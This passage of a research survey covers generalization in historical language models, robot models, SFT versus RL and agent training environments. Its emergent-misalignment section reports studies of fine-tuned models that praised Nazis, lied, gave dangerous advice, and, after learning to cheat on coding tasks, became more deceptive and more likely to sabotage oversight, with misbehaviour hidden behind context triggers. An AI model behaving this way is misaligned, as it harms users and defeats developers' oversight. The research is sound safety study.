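Luo and colleagues also built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Their collection has 54 billion tokens, far fewer than talkie's, and almost 98 per cent of it comes from books in Harvard's library. Training passed over the collection about two and a half times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ARC, two sets of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, in which a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short description. Almost every question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

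| Base model | Latest training text | Weights, billions | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

TypewriterLM scores about the same on the hard questions as the largest GPT-2, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of real reasoning ability. That seems generous, because both scores are only about three points above guessing. More strikingly, talkie needed 13 billion weights to do about as well on HellaSwag as GPT-2 did with 1.55 billion. But these models differ in size, design and amount of training as well as data. TypewriterLM also has no matching model trained on modern text, so the table cannot show how much of the difference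 comes from the text.

Part of the gap between historical and modern models comes from the wording of the test. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite them in an older style, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. GPT-2's score fell from 48.2 to 41.2 per cent and Qwen3-4B's from 66.2 to 54.0. TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2 to 40.0, and talkie's hardly changed. Both versions were meant to be equally difficult, so the change of style alone moved scores by up to 12 points. Modern tests therefore understate what some historical models can do and overstate the ability of modern ones.

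TypewriterLM is also useful because its developers tried harder to keep modern language out of fine-tuning. Each answer in the fine-tuning data could use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude wrote questions to go with the first 1,000 answers. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write such questions and kept about 288,000 question-and-answer pairs. In a comparison of chat answers, the best version won 46.5 per cent of the time against GPT-1900, which had learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. A model can evidently learn to follow instructions without modern answers, though modern models wrote some of the questions and filtered the results.

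Even this collection included text from after the cutoff. TypewriterLM contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to journals that the library had catalogued by the year each series began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

Other historical models include Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese. Such models might be expected to do best on questions about their own period, where all of their training is relevant, and *Chronologic* (2026) tests this. Talkie's base model comes first in every category when the test measures only the probability a model assigns to authentic period answers. When models have to write or choose an answer, talkie's chat version scores 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash,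 a large modern model. Talkie is better than Gemini at sounding like the right period, scoring 87.7 to 76.7 for matching the date, but Kimi K3, another large modern model, scores 94.8.

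## Robot models: varied data, more data and better design

Because talkie and its twin differ in their whole collection of training text, comparing them can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Robot data suits this question better because there is so little of it that researchers often know who recorded each hour, where, and during which task. They can then compare the effect of adding an hour from a new kitchen with that of adding another hour from an old one. Researchers make similar comparisons for language models that use tools.

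### From camera images to movements

π0.7 is a robot model that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe, it has about 5 billion weights and consists of two connected networks. The larger one started as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text. It takes in pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt such as "pick up the peeler". The smaller one, the action expert, uses the larger network's internal state to produce the next 50 movement commands, which is one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then produces 50 more from new images.

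The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into commands in five steps. This helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrations go around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would knock the cup over.

π0.7's training objective is close to a language model's, with recorded movements in place of text. The model therefore imitates recorded behaviour and receives no reward itself, although some recordings come from earlier models trained with RL.

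For longer jobs, a separate model turns an instruction like "clean the kitchen" into steps like "open the fridge door". An image generator can also draw what the cameras should show once each step is complete. Much of the planning therefore happens outside the network that moves the arms.

Most robot data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoVerse* that this requires physical hardware, expert operators and controlled set-ups, so datasets are slow and expensive to expand. Language models, by contrast, could start from text that people had already written for other reasons.

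### Removing the most varied fifth of the data

Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20 per cent of their data with the highest task diversity, and another without a random 20 per cent. They compared both with the model trained on all the data, using short tasks for which they had collected no robot data. Their full set of such tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. The full model and the version trained without a random 20 per cent both did significantly better on every task tested than the version trained without the most diverse data.

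The model that lost the varied fifth also had less data than the full model, so comparing only those two could not have separated the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Removing a random fifth takes away the same amount of data but leaves the mixture almost unchanged. Suppose a dataset has 800 recordings of shirt folding and one recording each of 200 other tasks. Removing 200 recordings at random leaves about 640 of shirt folding and 160 of other tasks, while removing the varied fifth leaves only the 800 of shirt folding. Both models then train on 800 recordings, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between them.

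The effect could still come from relevance rather than variety. A varied fifth of the data is more likely than a random fifth to include a recording of something like scooping rice, and the model may have needed that particular recording. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing such a large dataset cleanly by diversity is very hard.

They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a task is unseen, because the training data covers so many scenes that parts of a "new" task may appear in it under another label. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks it trained on, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

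One example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that a long search of the training data found two of the company's own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some from a public dataset made with a different robot arm. All looked quite different from what the robot did in the test. Given only the instruction, π0.7 completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team then used the spoken instructions from several such sessions to train the model that chooses the steps, and the robot did about as well without a coach. This required no new recordings of movements, so the robot had mainly needed to learn the order of the steps.

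### When more data makes a model worse

In another experiment, Ai and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the quantity and quality of the data. They ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality, then trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings and on all of them. Each larger set had a lower average quality than the one before.

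The team trained two models on each set, one with labels and one without. The labels gave each recording's length, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. The model trained with labels kept improving as the team added data, while the other could get worse because it imitated good and bad folding alike. The labelled model can learn from a clumsy recording what clumsy folding looks like, and in use its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

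The same recordings can therefore help one model and harm another. The labels are also data, but they help only because the developers designed the input to include them.

### More people or more places

EgoVerse addresses the scarcity of data by recording people instead of robots. The demonstrators wear cameras on their heads, and software estimates their hand positions. The collection has 1,362 hours of recordings from 2,087 people doing 1,965 tasks in 240 scenes.

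A collection like this varies in several ways at once, so one laboratory made a smaller, controlled set with 16 demonstrators and 16 scenes. This let it keep the hours of data fixed while changing the number of people or scenes. For example, two hours of data from a single scene could come from one person or from 16 people contributing seven and a half minutes each. The table gives the results for folding clothes.

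| Recording time | What varied | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours in one scene | 1 to 16 demonstrators | The demonstrator | More demonstrators helped |
| 8 hours in eight scenes | 4 to 12 demonstrators | The demonstrators | More demonstrators helped |
| Several different totals | 1 to 16 scenes | The scenes | More scenes helped at every total |
| 4 hours | 4 to 8 scenes, with 4 or 8 demonstrators | Both | More scenes helped, and extra demonstrators mattered less as scenes increased |

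Adding variety of one kind, such as more people or more places, mostly helped a model handle new cases of that kind. More data also helped up to a point. Beyond a moderate amount, more hours in the same scenes brought little improvement, but new scenes still brought measurable gains. This resembles the result for regression, where the new tasks had to combine directions that training had covered.

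These tests measured how far the model's predicted hand movements were from people's actual movements, without using a robot. A small prediction error at the wrong moment can make a robot drop a cup, while a large one may be harmless in a task that can be done many ways, such as folding a shirt. Punamiya and colleagues say robot trials are still needed to confirm the effects of scene and demonstrator variety.

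### Twenty tasks against sixty-nine

A robot model trained on more tasks does not always beat one trained on fewer, so varied data is not all that matters. Tsai, Jhang and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point Unlocks Spatial and Task Generalization*. They fine-tuned existing robot models on simulated tasks of picking up an object and placing it somewhere. They then changed the tests by either asking for a different object in a familiar scene or moving the objects.

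One of the models, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in 93.5 per cent of trials when nothing had changed. Its success rate fell to 31.2 per cent with a different target and 28.1 per cent with moved objects. Robot models often repeat the movement that went with a scene in training, even when the instruction is different.

The team's remedy is a small addition to the network. It starts with a point in the camera image that marks the target, and uses depth information to find that point's position in space. It then subtracts the position of the gripper:

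d = target position − gripper position

If the target is 50 cm in front of the robot's base and 10 cm high, and the gripper is 30 cm in front and 30 cm high, the offset d from the gripper to the target is 20 cm forward and 20 cm down. A two-layer network turns d into a list of numbers and feeds them straight into the action head, the part that produces movements. Once the object has risen more than a centimetre, the target switches to the place where the object should go.

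To find out why this works, Tsai and colleagues gave the model the same target point in other ways. All the versions below trained on 69 tasks, and the figures are percentages of successful trials.

| How the model receives the target | Different target | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| Image coordinates in the prompt | 42.5 | 31.7 |
| A mark on the image | 40.3 | 30.4 |
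| Image coordinates fed to the action head | 47.7 | 37.8 |
| Position in space, in the prompt | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Position in space relative to the gripper, fed to the action head | 77.5 | 60.2 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both versions receive essentially the same information about the target and train on the same tasks, yet one succeeds far more often. The team suggests that a network trained on language is poor at interpreting coordinates written as text, and that most of the geometric information is therefore lost before it reaches the action head.

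Tsai and colleagues then retrained every version on only 20 tasks, and all of them did worse than with 69. But the new design trained on 20 tasks still beat every other version trained on 69. How well these models coped with novelty therefore depended on their design as well as their data, because the design determined how much they could learn from each task.

The result is narrow. The tests were altered versions of the original 20 tasks, and the other 49 tasks were more picking and placing, so they added less variety than one might expect from 49 tasks. The simulator also supplied the target point in both training and testing, so the model didn't have to find the right object. And an arrow from the gripper to a target is useful for moving a bowl but would not specify how to fold a shirt. The design made the models more general within one kind of task, but this doesn't show that a clever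 design could replace varied data when the task itself is new.

### Can substitute data replace robot data?

Because robot data is scarce, developers look for substitutes such as simulations, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers. In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence (not the Levine behind talkie) argues against relying on them. A substitute is useful only where behaviour that works in it also works on the robot. More capable models are better at telling substitute data from real robot data, so they may learn separate behaviours for each and transfer less between them. Developers can hide the differences, but this weakens the model by removing information it could have used. Levine concludes that substitutes should supplement real robot data but not replace it.

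Other readers objected that much skill does come from substitutes. They argued that tennis players learn a lot from drills before they face strong opponents, so the important question is how much real practice they need. Another reader asked whether teleoperation counts as real, since it teaches a robot to act like a person steering a robot. Levine replied that some people had called the article obvious, but about half of them thought it was obviously right and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

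The robot trials in EgoVerse mostly support Levine. Punamiya and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of robot demonstrations plus varying amounts of human data. The models improved little with eight hours of varied human recordings alone, or with only recordings of people doing the robot's exact tasks in matching scenes. When the training data included two hours of the matching recordings, the varied recordings helped, and eight hours of them helped more than two. Varied human data seems to help only when some of the training data connects human movements to the robot's.

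Across three robots, adding human data improved scores by up to 30 per cent, but one robot got worse at packing groceries. The team suspects that the robot's body forced it to use a different method from the people in the recordings. This is consistent with the model having learned something true of people but not of that robot.

Other results suggest that supplementary data can be very valuable. Physical Intelligence retrained π0.5, an earlier model, without some of its data sources. Without web data, its success rate fell only from 83 to 82 per cent with familiar objects, but from 94 to 74 per cent with unfamiliar ones. Without one set of data from other robots, success with unfamiliar objects fell to 49 per cent, and without another it fell to 31 per cent. These versions also had less data overall, so the comparison is less controlled than the one with a random fifth of the data removed.

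The strong form of the argument, that a model learns only the structure of the substitute, fits π0.7 badly. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots, mostly small and light. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten expert operators who had never folded a shirt with those arms. People using the small robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but on the larger arms π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically, which suits them better. However, π0.7 had trained on other tasks with those arms, so it had real data about their movements.

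Levine's prediction about more capable models is also in doubt. The argument implies that transfer from human videos should shrink as models become more capable, but Physical Intelligence describes its December 2025 research as showing how such transfer emerges as robot models scale. Both could be true if the larger models had also trained on more real robot data, which would have given them more to connect the videos to.

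Avoiding substitutes does not guarantee that a model learns the right thing either. Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned and tested models in the same simulator, yet the models lost most of their skill when the instruction changed. They had learned a shortcut from training data that matched the test in almost every other way.

The roboticist Eric Jang once thought home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. Jang now thinks a model can learn broadly from another domain and then learn to control a robot from a small amount of real robot data. EgoVerse is compatible with this view, since its models used only about 150 to 300 robot demonstrations per task. However, those models learned a few set tasks, not general household work.

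Levine expects the supply of real data to grow once robots are useful enough to deploy, because they can then collect experience as they work. Levine told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that a company can put a robot to work sooner if it defines the robot's job more narrowly. A robot that only folds towels would soon produce thousands of hours of data, but the π0.7 ablation suggests that those hours would help less with new tasks than the same number of hours from many different jobs.

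## Fine-tuning a general model on one narrow task

A robot that only folds towels produces narrow data, but the model that controls it may already have learned a lot about other objects and tasks. Developers often fine-tune a general model on a single task in this way. This can change more than the model's performance on that task. Training on games lowered SIMA 2's scores in maths and science, and narrow training can also improve other skills or change how a model behaves towards people.

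### Imitation and RL on the same tasks

Whether a skill carries over depends partly on the training objective. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that takes in text and images. They then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

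One task was a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards, using each once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a jack, an 8, a 4 and a 2 could be solved under the training rule as 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24. Under the new rule that sum is 25, and a correct answer is (11 − 8) × 4 × 2.

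In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It trained with compass commands such as "northeast" and then had to use commands such as "slightly left". The team also varied appearances, training on black cards and testing on red ones, or training in New York and testing in cities around the world. The table gives success rates in per cent, measured per step in the rows on direction commands.

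| What was new in the test | Before | After more imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction commands, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction commands, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

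In all of these tests, imitation made the model worse and RL made it better. But RL's gains on new card values were small, and the model still failed about six in seven of those games. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent after imitation probably happened because the model kept giving the compass commands it had copied in training, even though the prompt listed different ones.

The two methods used the same tasks but slightly different data. In RL, a program scored each of the model's own attempts, commented on it and let the model try again. RL with up to ten tries raised the score on new card values by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for a single try. When RL began without any imitation training, the model's responses rambled so much that the program could not find an answer to reward. After too much imitation training, RL could not restore the model's ability to handle new rules.

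More varied examples can make up for much of imitation's weakness. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) varied the prompts during imitation, after which their model handled unfamiliar instructions well. Adding written-out reasoning helped with harder problems, such as larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With both changes, imitation matched or beat RL on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also questions the rule that imitation memorises and RL generalises, partly because Chu's team trained without long written-out reasoning.

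### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a larger change than a new rule in a familiar card game by training a model only on maths and measuring its performance in other subjects. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used about 47,000 maths problems. For imitation, they had a larger model write solutions and kept those with correct final answers. For RL, they rewarded correct answers to the same problems. The scores are percentages.

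| Test | Base model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Imitation and RL both taught the model something useful outside maths, and imitation did slightly better on planning. The main difference was in following instructions and conversing, which imitation badly damaged and RL preserved or improved. This supports a point in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons of the two methods measure whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones.

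Some of the gains may have come from teaching the base model to answer in the form a test expects, as with talkie, rather than from new ability. This seems likely given the score of only 10 per cent for conversation. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found that those trained with RL consistently transferred better, but these models differed in many ways besides the training objective.

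The team used KL divergence to compare the model's probabilities for each next token before and after training. The measure is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. On a test of following instructions, it was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after imitation of short solutions without written-out reasoning. The team also asked for a resignation email to a boss. RL had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the model's answer, while imitation of long solutions had changed 158, including many words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that are better suited to working through a maths problem than to writing a resignation email.

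Through imitation, the model evidently picked up the other model's verbal habits along with its maths, whereas RL adjusted text the model was already fairly likely to write. Training on the same maths problems can therefore produce a broad improvement or a mixture of gains and damage, depending on the objective and on where the solutions come from.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour beyond the training task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, where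 misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what developers intend. *Nature* later published the 2025 study.

The rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, put it at about 20 per cent for eight questions the original team had selected for their interesting answers. It was 6 per cent for 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how far the behaviour spread, though it is still high for a model fine-tuned only on code.

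Betley's team also made two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither dataset produced the broad effect. Because the second control had the same answers as the harmful version, insecure code alone could not explain the result. Betley's team suggested that the difference lay in what the code implied about the assistant, since hiding a flaw in someone's program suggests bad intentions in a way that giving a teacher a flawed example does not.

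A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model treats its training answers as the work of either a helpful or a malicious writer, and starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the malicious one. Suppose the malicious writer adds an unrequested flaw 90 per cent of the time, and the helpful writer does so by accident 5 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after each flawed answer:

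new odds = old odds × 0.90 / 0.05 = old odds × 18

After three such answers, the odds are nearly 6 to 1 that the writer is malicious. But if the user asked for the flaw, both writers would supply it about equally often, so the odds would hardly change. The example shows why identical code could have different effects, although fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps and doesn't actually apply Bayes' rule.

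In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence that GPT-4o does represent something like a malicious writer. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal state into many separate features, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. They think that models learn many such personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a persona that would give them, which also brings out its other behaviour.

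Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and all of these datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code. They also produced it with RL instead of imitation, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. A model trained by imitation could have copied the malice from its example answers, which came from a model told to answer badly. RL gives the model much less information, only a score for each attempt, so the team concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify. The model probably has some representation of it already.

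These answers are weak evidence of agency. A model that writes that it wants to rule the world may just be producing what a villain would say, and most of these tests did not check whether it would plan or act towards that goal. In a smaller but more relevant experiment by the same team, models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, although they did not become broadly misaligned.

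### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and stay harmless on every other subject. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why this does not usually happen. They obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, and compared it with the broad solution that ordinary fine-tuning finds. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how much a change of a given size in the weights lowers the training loss, and stability is how well the solution withstands small changes to the weights.

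This resembles the regression experiments with small transformers, in which training favoured learning a general method over memorising a pool of tasks. Giving bad answers on every topic may be simpler for a network to learn than giving them only on finance.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using different schedules for raising and lowering the step size during training. They looked for a run that had learned the advice better than another run but gave safer answers elsewhere. Apparent examples shrank as they collected more answers, and they found no meaningful alternative. This is fairly weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find, since they tried only a few schedules on one model and one dataset.

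Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that behaved better before fine-tuning worsened more. But they warned that this might reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as misaligned as the normal version, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

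Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account too. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal representation of each of 822 test questions was from its average representation of the training requests:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to questions that had been closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. When models were instead told to be evil, the average correlation was also close to zero, though it varied widely between models.

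This counts against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but does not rule out one that appears mainly in contexts similar to the training data. There may also be more than one kind of broad misalignment. Li and colleagues found a direction in the internal state of a model trained on insecure code that was associated with its misaligned answers. Removing this direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent.

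The form of the examples also matters. The team rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The rate of misaligned answers fell in both cases, by 52.5 per cent on average. The drop after converting advice to code fits the team's account, since code is less like the test questions than advice is, but the drop after converting code to advice is harder to explain that way.

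### How the effect varies between models

The original result has held up in GPT-4o, but many other models do not show it. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and counted a model as misaligned only if it became worse than a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o met this criterion. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met it in both of two training runs, and three more met it in one. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

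The subject of the training data changes this pattern. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which models with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. So size seems to matter most when the training data is very different from the test questions, as insecure code is. The medical result is also less surprising, because questions about harming people overlap with reckless advice to patients.

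With insecure code, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In the seven open-model runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, stopping training early would have kept it from becoming significant, and the model would still have learned 93 per cent of the task on average. This seems to conflict with the finding that the broad solution is easier to reach, but a model's score on the task can level off while its loss is still falling. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly grew as the training loss fell, so the last improvements in loss may come largely from the broad change.

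Another reported result, that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the protection and most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared.

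### Mixing good data with bad

Real training sets rarely consist entirely of bad examples. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared at a 75 per cent share for insecure code and a 25 per cent share for subtly wrong health advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat, and only one of them became significantly misaligned.

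Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning set may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, 22.3 per cent of answers were misaligned for the mixture with 20 per cent insecure code, and 25.0 per cent for the one with 90 per cent.

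Another experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes had evidently taught it to limit its bad behaviour to contexts related to fish. Misalignment also depended on context when the good data came after the bad. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat was misaligned in about 0.4 per cent of answers with the Python template, roughly ten times the rate without it.

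The teaching control needs a similar qualification. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching seemed harmless in ordinary tests. But when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as preparation for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, while the rate for models trained on secure code stayed close to zero. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3 per cent, so the contrast that Betley's team first reported in that model largely holds.

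The amount of bad data is also a poor guide to its effect because examples from the same narrow dataset can differ greatly in how far their influence spreads. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5 per cent of the bad examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while a different 5 per cent led to only 20 per cent.

Pretraining also affects how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with a good and a bad variant, and varied how much of the bad variant the pretraining data contained. When it contained more, fine-tuning on the bad variant of one hard task had a larger effect on other areas. The ratio of the change in those areas to the change in the trained area rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. What models learn about AI from real pretraining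 text may have similar effects.

### What makes data narrow

AlphaZero's chess network could represent only chess, but a language model can represent the same 6,000 programs as Python, as insecure code, as deception or as the work of a malicious person. All four descriptions fit the data, so which of them training strengthens also depends on the objective and on what the model learned before. Training a general model on a narrow subject can therefore strengthen broader concepts too, such as deception.

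Developers who want fine-tuning to have a narrow effect need data that rules out broader descriptions of the trained behavior. If the user in a training example asks for insecure code for a lesson, the request gives an innocent reason for the flaw. Varied instructions help in the same way when training a skill, because no single fixed rule works for all of them. But the poisoned fish recipes show that added examples can also make a description more precise, so that the model behaves badly only in the few conversations that resemble the harmful part of its training.

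## Training language models to act: tool-use environments and recorded agent runs

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour well outside it, but most models in those experiments only wrote text. Developers also train language models to take actions, such as querying a database, changing a booking or running a program, and then to read the result and choose the next step. In this section, a tool is software that a model can call, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city. The model writes the function's name and inputs in a fixed format, and a program called a scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the model's input.

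Ordinary web text describes many people doing such jobs but contains few records of an agent doing them, tool call by tool call. Developers therefore make most of this training material themselves, so they know how many tools, environments and tasks it contains and can test separately how variety and quantity affect an agent.

### How DeepSeek built its environments

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3.2 in December 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper that describes it, the model's RL covered about 85,000 agent tasks. Some 50,000 involved searching the web, 25,000 repairing software and 6,000 solving problems by running code, all with real tools. The other 4,417 covered jobs such as planning a journey and took place in 1,827 artificial environments. A language-model agent built these in five steps:

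1. Gather data. Given a type of task, the agent finds or generates relevant data and stores it in a database.
2. Write tools. The agent writes functions for that type of task, such as one that looks up a hotel's price.
3. Propose a task with a checker. The agent starts with a simple task and writes one program that solves it and another that checks the answer. The solving program may use the tools and do calculations but can't read the database directly, which ensures that the tools are sufficient. If the answer fails the check, the agent revises the programs until it passes.
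4. Raise the difficulty. The agent makes the task harder, updates both programs and adds tools if necessary.
5. Keep what is sometimes solved. DeepSeek discarded every task that V3.2 failed in all of 100 attempts.

The last step is necessary because this kind of RL compares attempts at the same task:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25, and training makes the successful actions more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. DeepMind filtered XLand's tasks for a similar reason, though it also removed tasks that were too easy.

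One of DeepSeek's tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou. No city, hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and everything must be in the city where the traveller stays that day. If the second day's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost under 350 yuan in total, at restaurants rated 4.0 or higher, and the attraction must cost under 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. The model has 15 tools, most of which look up one kind of fact, such as the restaurants in a city.

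Finding a valid plan is much harder than checking one. Suppose there are 20 cities, each with 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions. One day in one city allows 10 × 20 × 19 × 10 = 38,000 plans, and three days in different cities allow about 4 × 10¹⁷. To check a three-day plan, the checker only has to look up three hotels, six restaurants and three attractions. It accepts any plan that meets the conditions, so the reward depends on the plan itself and not on how the model found it.

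### Training on the artificial tasks alone

DeepSeek first tested whether the tasks were hard enough to be useful. On a random sample of 50 tasks, its earlier model V3.2-Exp solved 12 per cent at the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62 per cent. With four attempts, V3.2-Exp solved 26 per cent.

For the ablation, DeepSeek started with V3.2 after its imitation training and applied RL on the artificial tasks alone, without long written-out reasoning. The model improved substantially on three benchmarks whose tools and environments it had not trained on. In τ²-Bench, a model serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe use services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to tools. V3.2-Exp, whose RL environments for agents covered only search and code, did not improve on these benchmarks.

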